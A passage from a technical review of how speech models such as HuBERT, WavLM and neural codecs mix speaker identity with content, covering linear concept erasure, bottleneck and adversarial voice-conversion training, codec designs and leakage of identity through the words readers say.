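### How many people does a speaker subspace need?

To test whether 40 readers were too few, Naowarat and colleagues fitted LEACE in two other ways. They first fitted it on the data used to train the probes, so the speakers were the same. Leakage fell to 2.7%, exactly chance. Forty dimensions are therefore enough to capture the voices of 40 known people, but the subspace is hard to extend to others.

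In the second, they fitted the subspace on 1,172 other readers and increased its size. The first row shows the original run for comparison.

| Readers used for fitting | Dimensions | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 48.9 | 54.4 | 88.3 | 12.5 |
| 1,172 | 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
| 1,172 | 100 | 70.2 | 23.8 | 83.9 | 12.6 |
| 1,172 | 200 | 73.8 | 15.4 | 73.5 | 13.2 |
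| 1,172 | 300 | 75.6 | 11.3 | 60.5 | 14.0 |
| 1,172 | 400 | 76.7 | 8.7 | 44.9 | 15.2 |
| 1,172 | 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 30.2 | 17.1 |
| 1,172 | 600 | 78.3 | 5.3 | 19.0 | 21.3 |
| 1,172 | 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 |

Using more readers reduces leakage, but at 40 dimensions it is still 39.7%. The larger set also contains many more hours of speech, which may account for part of the improvement. Adding dimensions steadily reduces leakage, but the "speaker" subspace also captures more phone information as it grows. At 500 dimensions, a probe on this subspace identifies about 70% of phones correctly. At 700, leakage is within a percentage point of chance, but phone error outside the subspace has tripled.

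Removing 500 of the 768 dimensions interferes surprisingly little with identifying phones, leaving a phone error of 17.1%. Clean separation does not explain all of this. HuBERT must also spread phone information widely, since forty random directions are enough to identify well over half the phones. The 68 dimensions that remain in the last row of the table give a phone error of 36.6% and may encode phones no better than 68 chosen at random.

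The leakage figures also overstate how well the erasure works, because they describe single frames of 20 milliseconds. An accuracy of 6.9%, against 2.7% by chance, means that one frame gives only weak evidence about who is talking. But someone trying to identify a speaker would normally have a whole utterance, and weak evidence from hundreds of frames can add up.

Naowarat and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from the kind of concept involved. English has a fixed set of phones, so new recordings contain the same categories as old ones. But new speakers keep appearing, and each may differ from the rest along directions not found in any earlier sample. The researchers expect the same problem with faces and with the world's languages.

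### Layers that restore what was erased

Erasing a concept from one layer does not stop the next layer from rebuilding it. Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, demonstrated this on large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT fine-tuned for speech recognition. They used concept scrubbing, a procedure from the LEACE paper that fits an eraser to the first layer, feeds the erased vectors to the second layer, fits a new eraser to that layer's output, and so on to the top. They erased the speaker's recorded gender and tested on new speakers.

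Linear probes on the erased vectors did little better than chance at every layer. In the early layers, though, probes on the layer's output recovered gender almost completely, even though the layer's input no longer held any linear trace of it. This recovery weakened in the higher layers and stopped in the last two.

Part of the explanation is that a non-linear probe could still detect gender in the erased vectors, most easily in the early layers. For example, if two groups of frames have the same average but different amounts of scatter, the next layer can compute something like each frame's distance from the centre, and the average distance differs between the groups.

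Krishnan and colleagues also tested where in a recording gender information is located by training a probe at each of ten equally spaced frames per utterance. In the last four layers of both recognisers, the probes could detect gender almost only from the first and last frames. These frames are often silent, so the network must have moved the information there from elsewhere. Before wav2vec 2.0 was trained on transcripts, probes could detect gender at most positions. A concept is easier to erase when it is confined to a few frames, in directions that those frames share, than when it is present everywhere.

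The recognisers kept working after the scrubbing, at the following word error rates:

| Test data | wav2vec 2.0, before | After | HuBERT, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT | 23.96% | 24.18% | 19.23% | 21.57% |
| LibriSpeech | 2.76% | 2.77% | 2.07% | 2.90% |

Krishnan and colleagues call the effect slight, which is true for wav2vec 2.0. But HuBERT's errors rose in relative terms by 12% on TIMIT and 40% on LibriSpeech, a substantial increase for removing a two-way distinction. Some of that increase may come from editing every layer, regardless of which concept is removed.

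Belrose and colleagues ran the control that would settle this, but on language models rather than speech models. In LLaMA-7B, erasing a random subspace from every layer left the prediction loss at 0.69 bits per byte, while erasing each word's part of speech raised it to 1.73. An older, cruder method of erasing part of speech raised it to 3.24. The increase in loss therefore depends on the erasure method as well as on how much the network relies on the concept.

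### Subtracting a predicted voice

All of these methods use only the frame itself to decide what to remove. Eta-WavLM, the subtraction method by Ruggiero and colleagues described earlier, also uses a speaker embedding. After the subtraction, a classifier choosing among ten speakers was still right 55.7% of the time.

The result fits LEACE's theory. Linear regression leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with its inputs, so on the data used for fitting, no linear formula could recover the speaker embedding from the frames left after subtraction. But the classifier's task was to identify the speaker. If people's average frames differ in ways that the embedding does not capture linearly, those differences remain and the classifier could use them.

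Ruggiero and colleagues fitted the regression on nearly 1,000 hours of LibriSpeech and tested it on ten people from a separate part, so a shortage of speech is unlikely to explain the speaker information that remains. The number of directions may matter more. They had compressed the embedding to 128 numbers, so the subtraction can remove differences along at most 128 directions. Speaker accuracy was higher with 64 numbers (58.1%) than with 128, and higher still with all 192 (60.9%), so adding directions from the less informative part of the embedding does not by itself help.

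Ruggiero and colleagues also plotted the frames of five speakers in two dimensions. The original features formed a cluster for each person, and after subtraction the clusters disappeared. Some speaker information remains despite the plot's appearance, since a classifier can still identify the speaker among ten people more than half the time. Reducing 1,024 dimensions to two can easily hide information that a classifier finds in the other dimensions.

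In voice conversion, the subtracted features beat several alternatives, including standardising each utterance so that all utterances have the same average and spread in each dimension. For one target voice, standardising gave a word error rate of 4.1%, against 3.8% for subtraction, and its output resembled the source speaker somewhat more. Partial removal of speaker information can therefore be useful, even though it falls well short of making speakers anonymous.

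### Does an attribution share measure information?

Li, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Speaker Disentanglement of Speech Pre-trained Models via Interpretability*, measure residual speaker information differently. They average a model's frames over an utterance and join the result to a speaker embedding from a separate network. They then train a classifier to identify which of 40 speakers is talking from the combined vector, and it reaches 100% accuracy on its training data. Finally, they apply SHAP, which divides a classifier's output among its inputs according to how much each one contributes. Their measure is the share attributed to the model's own features.

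By this measure, the residual is 18.8% for layer 21 of HuBERT Large, 14.2% for layer 9 of HuBERT Base and 9.3% for WavLM Base+. It is 5.5% for ContentVec, a version of HuBERT trained to remove speaker information.

The trouble is that the speaker embedding already tells the classifier everything it needs. Suppose that the content features and the speaker embedding each contain one number, and that both numbers identify the speaker perfectly. Call them c and s. A classifier could use the score

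w · c + (1 − w) · s

with any w from 0 to 1 and never make a mistake. SHAP would assign the content a share of w. The residual could come out at 5% or 95% with exactly the same information in c, depending on where training happened to settle. A low share shows that this classifier made little use of the features, and leaves open how well another could do with the features alone. Li and colleagues themselves quote a speaker-identification accuracy of 37.7% for ContentVec, down from 73.7%, which is a great deal of identity for a residual of 5.5%.

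The removal experiments support the same conclusion. One filter multiplies the ten of 1,024 dimensions with the highest attribution by a constant. This reduced the residual from 18.8% to 4.7% at one setting and to 10.1% at another. But multiplying by a nonzero constant is reversible. A new linear probe could undo it by adjusting ten weights, so the features contain as much speaker information after the filter as before.

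The other filter adds random noise, mostly to dimensions whose attributions are far from the average. At its strongest setting, the residual fell to 0.00%, while the word error rate rose only from 2.11% to 2.30%. The noise destroys some information, but it averages out to zero for every speaker, so the speakers' average vectors stay as far apart as before. Belrose and colleagues' theorem implies that some linear classifier can still beat guessing. Li and colleagues do not report the accuracy of a speaker probe trained afresh on the filtered features, which would show how much identity survives.

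### Erasure against any classifier

To prevent non-linear classifiers from identifying speakers, every speaker's frames would need the same distribution, including its spread and shape, not just the same average. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can achieve this in general without damaging other information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. In the worst case, a representation could hold the information to be removed in encrypted form, where neither an eraser nor an ordinary classifier could find it.

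One early approach was to map the vectors into a much larger space of non-linear features and erase the concept linearly there. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this stops linear classifiers in the larger space, but a classifier that is non-linear in that space can still recover the concept. Across three text datasets, they found that the best earlier methods left classifiers 8 to 14 points above chance.

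Newer methods are designed to remove a concept from the whole distribution of vectors. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, search for a projection that makes the distributions for all classes similar, and let the user choose how many dimensions to keep. Akbari and colleagues' Obliviator reshapes the vectors in many small steps, each reducing their statistical dependence on the concept. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train one network to compress the vector and another to rebuild it from the compressed version and the concept label. They add a penalty if the compressed version depends on the label.

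All three groups tested removing gender from BERT's vectors for the biographies. The last three results in the table come from Simai and colleagues' comparison. Because the studies used different procedures, small gaps between their results are unimportant.

| Representation | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| Projection to 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
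| Projection to 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Compress and rebuild | about 56% | about 74% |

Chance accuracy for gender is 53.5%. LEACE, which prevents only linear classifiers from recovering gender, lowered profession accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% in Belrose and colleagues' test. Protecting against stronger classifiers lowers profession accuracy more, but newer methods have quickly reduced that loss, so a large loss under one method is weak evidence that the loss is unavoidable. The loss also depends on the model. Obliviator removed gender with only a mild loss when it used profession labels and vectors from DeepSeek, a larger language model. Akbari and colleagues infer that the loss reflects what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a fixed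 link between gender and profession.

Near-chance accuracy is evidence only about the classifiers tested. Simai and colleagues prove a guarantee against all classifiers, but it requires perfect reconstruction and a compressed version that is fully independent of the concept. Training on finite data ensures neither. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) presents a function that guarantees perfect erasure if the vectors can take only a finite set of values with a known distribution, but that distribution is hard to estimate from few samples.

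Speaker identity would be harder to remove than gender. Saillenfest and Lemberger's method compares the distributions of every pair of classes. Two genders make one pair, 40 speakers make 780, and the 1,172 readers in Naowarat and colleagues' largest run make 686,206. The method also needs enough frames from each person to estimate a distribution, and the result would still have to hold for new speakers.

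Simai and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the concept. If any of it reveals the concept, no method can both erase the concept completely and preserve everything worth keeping. In a simulation, small departures from independence did only a little damage. In speech, the assumption fails to the extent that people's words help identify them, and erasing their identity completely would then require changing what they said.

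## Models trained to separate voice from content

Linear erasure and subtraction change the vectors of an already trained model. The alternative is to train a network so that one part of its representation, the content code, leaves out the voice from the start. Most such networks are autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses a recording into a code and a decoder rebuilds the recording from it. Information about the voice helps the decoder rebuild the recording, so the training must be designed to make the encoder remove that information.

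### Making the code too small for the voice

AutoVC, a voice conversion system that Qian, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *AUTOVC* (2019), relies on the size of its encoder's output, the code, to separate voice from content. Its decoder receives the code together with a speaker embedding from a separate network already trained to distinguish speakers. During training, the code and the embedding come from the same person, and the system learns to reproduce its input. The embedding already describes the voice, so the code doesn't need to. If the code has just enough room for everything else, it should leave the voice out. To convert a recording, the user replaces the embedding with another person's.

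A limit of this kind is called a bottleneck. AutoVC's encoder takes in 80 numbers per frame and reduces each half-second of speech from 2,560 numbers to 64. Qian and colleagues also built versions with a narrower and a wider bottleneck. They then trained a classifier to tell from the code which of 40 people was speaking.

| Code | Numbers per half-second | Rebuilding error | Speaker accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
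| Narrow | 8 | 34.6 | 7.5% |
| AutoVC | 64 | 8.59 | 12.0% |
| Wide | 2,048 | 3.85 | 70.5% |

The wide code reproduces speech best but reveals the speaker, while the narrow code loses too much content. AutoVC's setting is a good compromise, though the classifier's 12% accuracy at identifying speakers is still almost five times the chance level of 2.5%. The classifier would probably do worse on new recordings, because these scores are for its training data.

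Qian and colleagues also proved that, for long recordings and a code of the right size, some encoder and decoder would come arbitrarily close to perfect conversion. The proof assumes that the embedding is identical for every recording of the same person. Real embeddings vary with the recording session, as Stan found, so training may still favor a code that carries whatever the embedding gets wrong. The theorem shows that a suitable encoder exists, but training may not find it.

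### Penalising and disguising the voice

A year earlier, Chou, Yeh and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-target Voice Conversion without Parallel Data by Adversarially Learning Disentangled Audio Representations*, had penalised speaker information directly. They trained a classifier to name the speaker from the code and, in alternation, trained the encoder to make that classifier fail. The encoder and decoder minimise

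L = L_rec − λ · L_cls

where L_rec is the rebuilding error, L_cls is the classifier's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A new classifier, trained after the encoder was finished, chose the correct speaker out of 20 with an accuracy of 91.6% without the penalty and 45.1% with it.

A classifier can therefore still identify the speaker from the penalised code nine times as often as chance. The encoder had learned to defeat the classifier used in training, but a new classifier of the same design could detect speaker information that the first had missed. A classifier given AutoVC's code identified the same 20 speakers with 14.2% accuracy. Qian and colleagues conclude that tuning the size of the code works better than adversarial training, although the two systems differ in other ways.

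ContentVec, the version of HuBERT mentioned earlier, combines three other techniques, which Qian, Zhang and colleagues describe in *ContentVec* (2022). One of them changes the cluster labels that HuBERT learns to predict, which normally carry some information about the speaker. The researchers converted all 960 hours of training speech to one person's voice before computing the labels, so that knowing the original voice would hardly help to predict them.

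They also fed the network two disguised copies of each recording and penalised differences between the vectors for the same moment. Each disguise imitates a different speaker by multiplying all the formants by one random factor, as a longer or shorter vocal tract would, and the pitch by another. Finally, they gave the prediction layers a speaker embedding. If the labels still contain speaker information, those layers can get it from the embedding instead of the features.

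ContentVec had an error of 6.32% in phone discrimination across speakers, compared with 7.20% for a HuBERT trained the same way without these techniques. Leaving out any one technique raised the error to between 6.9% and 7.1%. Along with the drop in speaker identification noted earlier, ContentVec became worse at classifying accents, which the disguises do not deliberately alter.

### What recordings alone cannot settle

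All these methods use knowledge from outside the recordings, such as speaker labels or the physics of formants. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method can separate the factors behind arbitrary data without assumptions about both the model and the data.

A simple case gives the idea of the proof. Suppose that every recording depends on just two numbers, v for the voice and c for the content, and that each varies independently along the standard bell curve. A plot of v against c is a round cloud of points, which looks the same after any rotation. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives two new numbers:

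a = (v + c) / √2  and  b = (v − c) / √2

The rotated numbers a and b also vary independently along the standard bell curve. If one process turns v and c into sound, another could start from a and b, undo the rotation and produce exactly the same recordings. But changing only the voice changes both a and b. Recordings alone therefore cannot determine which pair of numbers a method should recover.

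The theorem covers any number of independent, continuous factors. If a factor does not follow a bell curve, the proof stretches it until it does, applies the rotation, and then reverses the stretching. Infinitely many rotations work, so infinitely many mixed-up descriptions fit the data as well as the true one.

This further weakens Liu and colleagues' argument that speaker and phone should separate because they vary independently, since a and b are also independent in the example. Something else about speech or the network must favour the right description.

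Real data may well have such structure. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that some models may naturally settle on the true factors. But when Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, the random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no way to tell, without labels, which models had separated the factors well.

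A speaker's voice stays roughly the same throughout a recording while the phones keep changing, and a network can use this difference to separate voice from words without speaker labels. However, the microphone, the room and often the speaker's mood also stay the same, so such a method separates what is constant from what changes, which only partly matches the division between voice and words.

### Why good conversion is weak evidence

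In AutoVC's theory, a code that contains no speaker identity leads to good conversion. But good conversion doesn't prove that the code is free of identity, because the decoder may not use whatever identity remains. During training, that identity always matches the voice supplied to the decoder, so the decoder can learn to rely on either.

In the ContentVec evaluation, Qian and colleagues trained the same voice conversion system on features from HuBERT and from ContentVec, then measured how similar the output was to the target speaker, with 1 as the maximum. HuBERT's features scored about 0.90 and ContentVec's about 0.93, a small gap given how much more speaker information HuBERT's features contain. The researchers attribute much of the separation to the decoder. LinearVC also converts voices well, even though the WavLM vectors it uses clearly identify the source speaker.

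### A generator that receives only the code

Torres, Roebel and Obin (2026), in *A Comprehensive Study of Content Representations for Speech Synthesis*, avoid this problem by making the content code the generator's only source of information about the voice. The generator has to fill in whatever the code leaves out, so if the output consistently resembles the source speaker, the code must contain information about that speaker's voice.

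They trained a separate copy of the same generator, with about 67 million parameters, for each representation. The speech came from LibriTTS, a collection of audiobook readings, and every representation had 50 frames per second. As in the privacy tests described earlier, they then used a speaker verifier to compare the generated speech with real recordings of the source speaker. An equal error rate (EER) of 50% means the verifier did no better than chance.

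The representations included HuBERT's layer-6 vectors and ContentVec. Torres and colleagues also trained a small speech recogniser on top of HuBERT. They took the recogniser's features just before or just after a step that rounds each frame to one of 256 learned codes. A similar network learned to reconstruct HuBERT's vectors from 256 codes, without transcripts. The clusters in the table come from k-means, which sorts HuBERT's frames into 256 groups of similar vectors. The phone probabilities are 40 numbers per frame, one for each of 39 phones and one for silence.

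| Representation | EER against source | Gender accuracy | Word errors | Pitch correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 1.3% | 98.7% | 0.5% | 0.94 |
| ContentVec | 16.3% | 91.0% | 0.6% | 0.88 |
| Recogniser, continuous | 8.6% | 99.0% | 0.7% | 0.83 |
| Recogniser, continuous, 8 dimensions | 39.7% | 71.9% | 2.4% | 0.35 |
| Recogniser, 256 codes | 46.6% | 53.0% | 2.7% | 0.33 |
| Reconstruction, 256 codes | 15.7% | 99.2% | 1.1% | 0.87 |
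| HuBERT clusters, 256 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 2.3% | 0.41 |
| Phone probabilities | 40.0% | 74.9% | 2.0% | 0.31 |

The gender column shows how often a classifier recovered the source speaker's gender from the output. Always guessing "female" would be right 52.9% of the time. Word errors are differences between a recogniser's transcripts of the original and generated speech, counted only for utterances where it transcribed the original correctly.

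With HuBERT's vectors, the generator reproduces the source voice almost perfectly, with an EER of 1.3% compared with 0.5% for real recordings. ContentVec removes some of the speaker's identity but leaves far more than expected from a model trained to remove it, and the output keeps the source speaker's gender in 91% of cases.

Torres and colleagues conclude that separating voice from content requires both supervision with linguistic content and limited capacity. The recogniser is trained on transcripts, but its continuous features still carry the voice, with an EER of only 8.6%. Rounding them to 256 codes raises the EER to 46.6%, which Torres and colleagues describe as indistinguishable from chance. Limited capacity is not enough by itself, since the reconstruction codes have exactly the same capacity as the recogniser's codes but an EER of 15.7%.

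Rounding matters mainly because it limits capacity. When Torres and colleagues reduced the recogniser's continuous features from 256 dimensions to 8 without rounding them, the EER rose from 8.6% to 39.7%. The number of codes matters less than the training objective. Using 64 codes instead of 256 raised the EER only to 48.4% for the recogniser and 20.3% for the model trained on reconstruction.

A small code can still reveal the speaker. Each choice among 256 codes takes 8 bits, so 50 codes a second carry up to 400 bits per second, or 2,000 bits in five seconds. Identifying one person among a thousand takes only about 10 bits. Any code with enough room for the words also has room for the speaker's identity. Training keeps the identity out by rewarding the encoder more for using those bits on other information.

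The cluster result complicates the conclusion that supervision is necessary, because clustering uses no transcripts yet hides the speaker much better than the reconstruction codes do. One likely reason is that clustering handles each frame separately, so the 256 groups mostly reflect the largest differences between frames, which are phonetic. The reconstruction network combines neighbouring frames, so it could spread information about the voice across many of them.

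The reconstruction codes are also an incomplete test of AutoVC's idea. The network that produced them had no speaker embedding, so the codes had to carry the voice to reproduce HuBERT's vectors. A bottleneck might work without transcripts if the decoder received the voice from another source.

Hiding the speaker makes the generated words and intonation less accurate. The word error rate is 0.5% with HuBERT's vectors and 2.7% with the recogniser's 256 codes. In fast or unusual speech, the encoder sometimes assigns frames to the wrong sound, and the generator then produces natural-sounding speech with the wrong words. The correlation between the original and generated pitch falls from 0.94 to 0.33, close to the 0.31 for phone probabilities. It would be unlikely to reach zero, because the words also influence the pitch contour.

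The method gives a lower bound on the speaker information in a code, because the generator may fail to use a faint trace and the verifier may fail to detect it. A low EER is therefore strong evidence that the code retains the speaker's identity, but a high EER is weaker evidence that it doesn't. Torres and colleagues repeated two of the tests with a generator three times as large. The EER was 34.8% for the clusters and 47.7% for the recogniser's codes, neither significantly different from the result with the original generator.

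A larger generator does not improve the verifier, though. Torres and colleagues used a publicly available verifier, and retraining it on the generated speech, as attackers in the VoicePrivacy challenge would, might lower the 46.6%.

### Codecs with a separate stream for the voice

Audio codecs compress sound into codes for storage or transmission, and speech language models can predict these codes much as text models predict words. Several codecs from 2026 split a recording into a local stream that changes over time and a global part that describes the whole recording.

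*Kanade* (Huang, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a codec that uses no adversarial classifier, disguised voices or transcripts. The codec compresses WavLM's layers 6 and 9 into a stream of 12.5 or 25 codes per second, each chosen from 12,800 possibilities. It computes a single vector for the whole recording from layers 1 and 2. One vector cannot hold a sequence of words, and the code stream has little room to repeat what the vector provides. The design resembles AutoVC's, except that Kanade learns its own description of the voice.

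Huang and colleagues tested the parts separately. They trained a speaker-recognition network on the codes alone, using VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrity recordings. They also combined one speaker's codes with another's global part and checked whether a verifier could tell the result from the second speaker's real speech. A high EER is better in both tests.

| Codec | Speaker identification from codes | EER from codes | Conversion EER |
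|---|---|---|---|
| FACodec | 76.8% | 8.9% | 15.2% |
| TiCodec | 56.2% | 13.4% | 5.4% |
| BiCodec | 0.5% | 38.7% | 18.5% |
| Kanade, 25 codes per second | 0.3% | 36.2% | 30.7% |
| Kanade, 12.5 codes per second | 0.2% | 44.1% | 32.0% |

FACodec and TiCodec also aim to separate the voice, but their content codes contain most of the speaker information. Kanade's codes contain much less, and its conversions are about as convincing as LinearVC's, which had an EER of 29.7% in the same test. This suggests that a bottleneck can remove most of the voice without transcripts if the decoder can get the voice from another source. But Torres and colleagues did not test Kanade with their generator, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

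Judged by identification score alone, Kanade's codes look almost free of speaker information at both rates. The EERs differ clearly, though, and the higher rate's 36.2% is well below the 50% expected by chance. Halving the rate hides the speaker better but raises the word error rate of rebuilt speech from 2.4% to 3.3%. In *ProsoCodec* (2026), a codec for voice conversion, more bits likewise improved the rebuilt speech but let through more of the source voice.

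*SDP-Codec* (Kim and Nam, 2026) also uses a small set of codes, with 300 or 1,536 entries. So few codes would lose much of the intonation, so the model adds the pitch contour before the final compression, after rescaling it to remove the speaker's usual pitch and range. The decoder restores these from the global part. The codes can then record whether the voice rises or falls without recording how high it is.

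A probe trained on LibriTTS, which has more than 2,000 readers, identified the speaker from SDP-Codec's codes with 6.9% accuracy for the small model and 4.5% for the large one. Its accuracy was 9.0% for BiCodec and 15.5% for LSCodec, which uses disguised voices in training. Word accuracy is again lower than BiCodec's, with a word error rate of 3.1% for speech rebuilt by the large SDP-Codec, compared with 2.0% for BiCodec.

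*21Codec* (Lindevelt, Verberne and Broekens, 2026) combines an adversarial classifier with shifted formants. Its encoder learns to make the classifier assign every speaker the same probability, and its decoder receives a separate speaker embedding. After training, a new probe still identified the correct speaker among 41,481 in 5.14% of cases, compared with 7.36% for a version without these techniques. A uniform random guess would be correct about 0.002% of the time.

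The gap between 5.14% and 0.002% overstates how much of the voice remains in the codes. The training mixture draws 30% of its samples from 44 audiobook readers. If the test recordings follow the same mixture, always naming one of those readers would be right about 0.7% of the time. A probe that recognised only which of the seven collections a recording came from could reach about 1.3%. But 5.14% is about four times that, so the codes must reveal more about the speaker than which collection the recording came from.

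The converted speech still sounds like the target. Listeners rated its similarity to the target 3.58 on a five-point scale when source and target spoke the same language, compared with 3.89 for two real recordings of the same person. On an automatic measure, its similarity to the source speaker was 0.283, somewhat above the 0.191 between different people. The devices roughly doubled the word error rate of rebuilt speech, from 4.7% to 9.5%. Lindevelt and colleagues note that they stopped training before the model fully converged.

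### When probes and output disagree

21Codec converts well although a probe finds speaker information in its codes. In Huang and colleagues' test, a probe found almost no speaker information in BiCodec's codes, but BiCodec's conversions were easy to tell from the target's real speech. *CleanCodec* (2026), which introduces another codec, reports that replacing BiCodec's global part rarely changed the speaker, so the voice must be in the codes.

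Another of Huang and colleagues' experiments suggests why the probe missed the voice. When they trained a speech recogniser on BiCodec's codes, its word error rate was 100.1%, so it learned almost nothing. Yet BiCodec's own decoder turns the codes into speech with a word error rate of only 2.5%. The codes contain the words, but in a form the recogniser could not learn to use, and the same is probably true of the voice. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that information is missing, unless a similar probe can extract something else from the same codes.

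*Beyond Cross-Reconstruction*, the study whose probes found leakage that output tests had missed, examines codecs with one stream for speech (both words and voice) and another for room acoustics. A probe identified the correct speaker out of 100 with 83.1% accuracy from the speech stream and 26.3% from the room stream. The study describes speaker identity as effectively confined to the speech stream, but 26.3% is far above the 1% expected by chance.

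Information about the room was less well confined to its own stream. Probes could estimate reverberation time, the time sound takes to die away, from both streams. Their estimates correlated with the true values at about 0.9 for the room stream and above 0.75 for the speech stream.

This asymmetry comes from the training, which swaps the room streams of different speakers and requires the decoder to keep the original voice. Any speaker information in the room stream would cause errors, so the encoder learns to remove it. Room information in the speech stream is not penalised, because the decoder can ignore it and use the room stream instead. Output quality does not reveal whether the speaker has been separated. One version, trained to remove reverberation but not to swap the streams, produced speech of competitive quality with no detectable separation of the speaker.

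Plots can also miss speaker information. SpeechTokenizer, a codec from 2023, represents each frame with a stack of codes. The first is trained to imitate HuBERT and is meant to hold the content, while the rest hold the voice. Sadok, Hauret and Bavu (2025), in *Bringing Interpretability to Neural Audio Codecs*, plotted averages of these codes in two dimensions and found hardly any grouping by speaker in the first. But when Torres and colleagues' generator received only that code, the EER against the source speaker was 28.8%, well below the 50% expected by chance, so the code still carried information about the voice. Content also leaks into the remaining codes. When Huang and colleagues combined the first code of one speaker with the remaining codes of another, the word error rate rose to 74.7%.

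Different speaker traits also appear at different depths in such stacks. In *Probing Neural Audio Codecs with Speaker Traits and Speech Characteristics*, Lee, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 17 codecs by rebuilding speech from the first code alone, then the first two, and so on. At each step, they checked how closely automatic classifiers' decisions about the rebuilt speech matched those about the original. A speaker's sex generally became recognisable after the fewest codes, accent and emotion took more, and age group and voice quality took the most.

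## Identity carried by the words and their timing

A content code with no trace of the voice can still identify the speaker, because people differ in what they say and how they time it. Leakage may therefore occur because the model mixes voice and content, or because the two are correlated in the recordings. Better training can reduce the mixing, but no training can remove the correlation while preserving the content.

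### A lower bound on leakage

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Write I(S; C) for the information that the content C gives about the speaker S. If a listener or a program can recover C from a representation Z, then

I(S; Z) ≥ I(S; C)

so Z carries at least as much information about the speaker as the content does. The proof is short. Anyone who has Z can work out C, so having both is no better than having Z alone, and

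I(S; Z) = I(S; Z, C) = I(S; C) + I(S; Z | C)

where I(S; Z | C) is what Z adds about the speaker for someone who already knows the content. This quantity can't be negative, which gives the bound.

The equation also separates the two causes of leakage. I(S; C) comes from the recordings and is the same for every representation that preserves the content. I(S; Z | C) depends on the model and would be zero in an ideal content code.

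Suppose that Ana and Ben are equally likely to be speaking, and that Ana says "sofa" 75% of the time and "couch" otherwise, while Ben says "sofa" only 25% of the time. Before either word occurs, the uncertainty about the speaker is 1 bit. After "sofa", the speaker is Ana with a probability of 0.75, which leaves

−0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.81 bits

and "couch" leaves the same amount. Each use of the word therefore gives about 0.19 bits. A guess based on one use is right 75% of the time. If the choices are independent, going by the majority is right 84% of the time after three uses and 95% after nine. No method of removing the voice could lower these figures while keeping every word.

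If a code garbles some of the words, the bound still holds for whatever transcript a recogniser can recover from it. The size of I(S; C) for real speech has to be measured.

### Recognising readers by their books

In *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation*, Franzreb, Das and colleagues (2026) transcribed each recording with a speech recogniser and had a synthesiser read the transcript aloud. This kept only the words and removed the original timbre, pitch and timing. They then trained a speaker-recognition network on this synthesised speech and tested whether it could match an utterance to the right person, given 20 other utterances from each speaker.

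On LibriSpeech, the equal error rate (EER) was 34.8%, where chance is 50%. To find out what the network was using, Franzreb and colleagues replaced the audio with a list of phones, with or without their durations. They repeated the tests on EdAcc, a collection of conversations between people with many accents. The table gives the EERs in per cent for networks trained on LibriSpeech.

| Test speech | Input to the network | Original speech | Re-synthesised from text |
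|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | Spectrogram | 0.4 | 34.8 |
| | Phones and durations | 23.7 | 34.5 |
| | Phones only | 30.4 | 32.3 |
| EdAcc | Spectrogram | 6.5 | 45.9 |
| | Phones and durations | 39.0 | 45.0 |
| | Phones only | 42.1 | 48.5 |

For LibriSpeech, the sequence of phones alone gives an EER of 30.4% on the original recordings and 32.3% after re-synthesis. The two are close because both versions contain the same phones, apart from transcription errors. The words are therefore enough to explain all the speaker information the network extracted from the re-synthesised audio.

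LibriSpeech readers can be recognised by their words because they mostly read different books. The easiest reader to identify, with an EER of 7.9%, was reading *The Theory of the Leisure Class*. Franzreb and colleagues also counted how often each of 39 phones occurred in each reader's text. Readers with more unusual counts tended to be easier to identify (correlation magnitude 0.59).

Gaznepoglu, Leschanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Say*, reached almost the same EER without any audio. They trained the language model BERT to tell readers apart using the correct transcripts, and its average EER was 33.7% for women and 36.3% for men. The EER varied widely between readers. It was 4.1% for the reader of *The Theory of the Leisure Class* and 1.6% for another reader, whose text was full of words such as "church" and "heretics". A third reader's text was about military matters,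 but only some of the utterances contained military words, and the EER was 50.1%. Only 10 of the 58 enrolled readers had an EER below 20%.

The measured leakage also depends on the network. Franzreb and colleagues note that the standard test of the VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge, whose network has half as many channels, gave an EER of 48.2% for speech re-synthesised from text, which looks like almost perfect privacy. The synthesis systems may also have differed, but the words were available to both networks. An even better network might lower the EER below 34.8%.

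### What this means for leakage measured on LibriSpeech

Many of the leakage figures in earlier sections come from the audiobook readings in LibriSpeech and LibriTTS. The wording of the books can affect these figures more when a test uses more speech at once. A single frame mostly reflects one phone and its neighbours, so it can reveal little about a reader's vocabulary. The books are therefore unlikely to explain why speaker subspaces failed on new readers, since that failure appeared in single frames.

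In tests on whole utterances, the words are more likely to help identify the speaker. For *LiveAnon*, a system that disguises voices in real time, a linear probe on features from a speech recogniser identified the correct reader out of 40 28.75% of the time, against 2.5% by chance. Each reader's training and test utterances presumably often came from the same book. Averaging over an utterance keeps its overall mix of sounds, so part of that accuracy could come from vocabulary.

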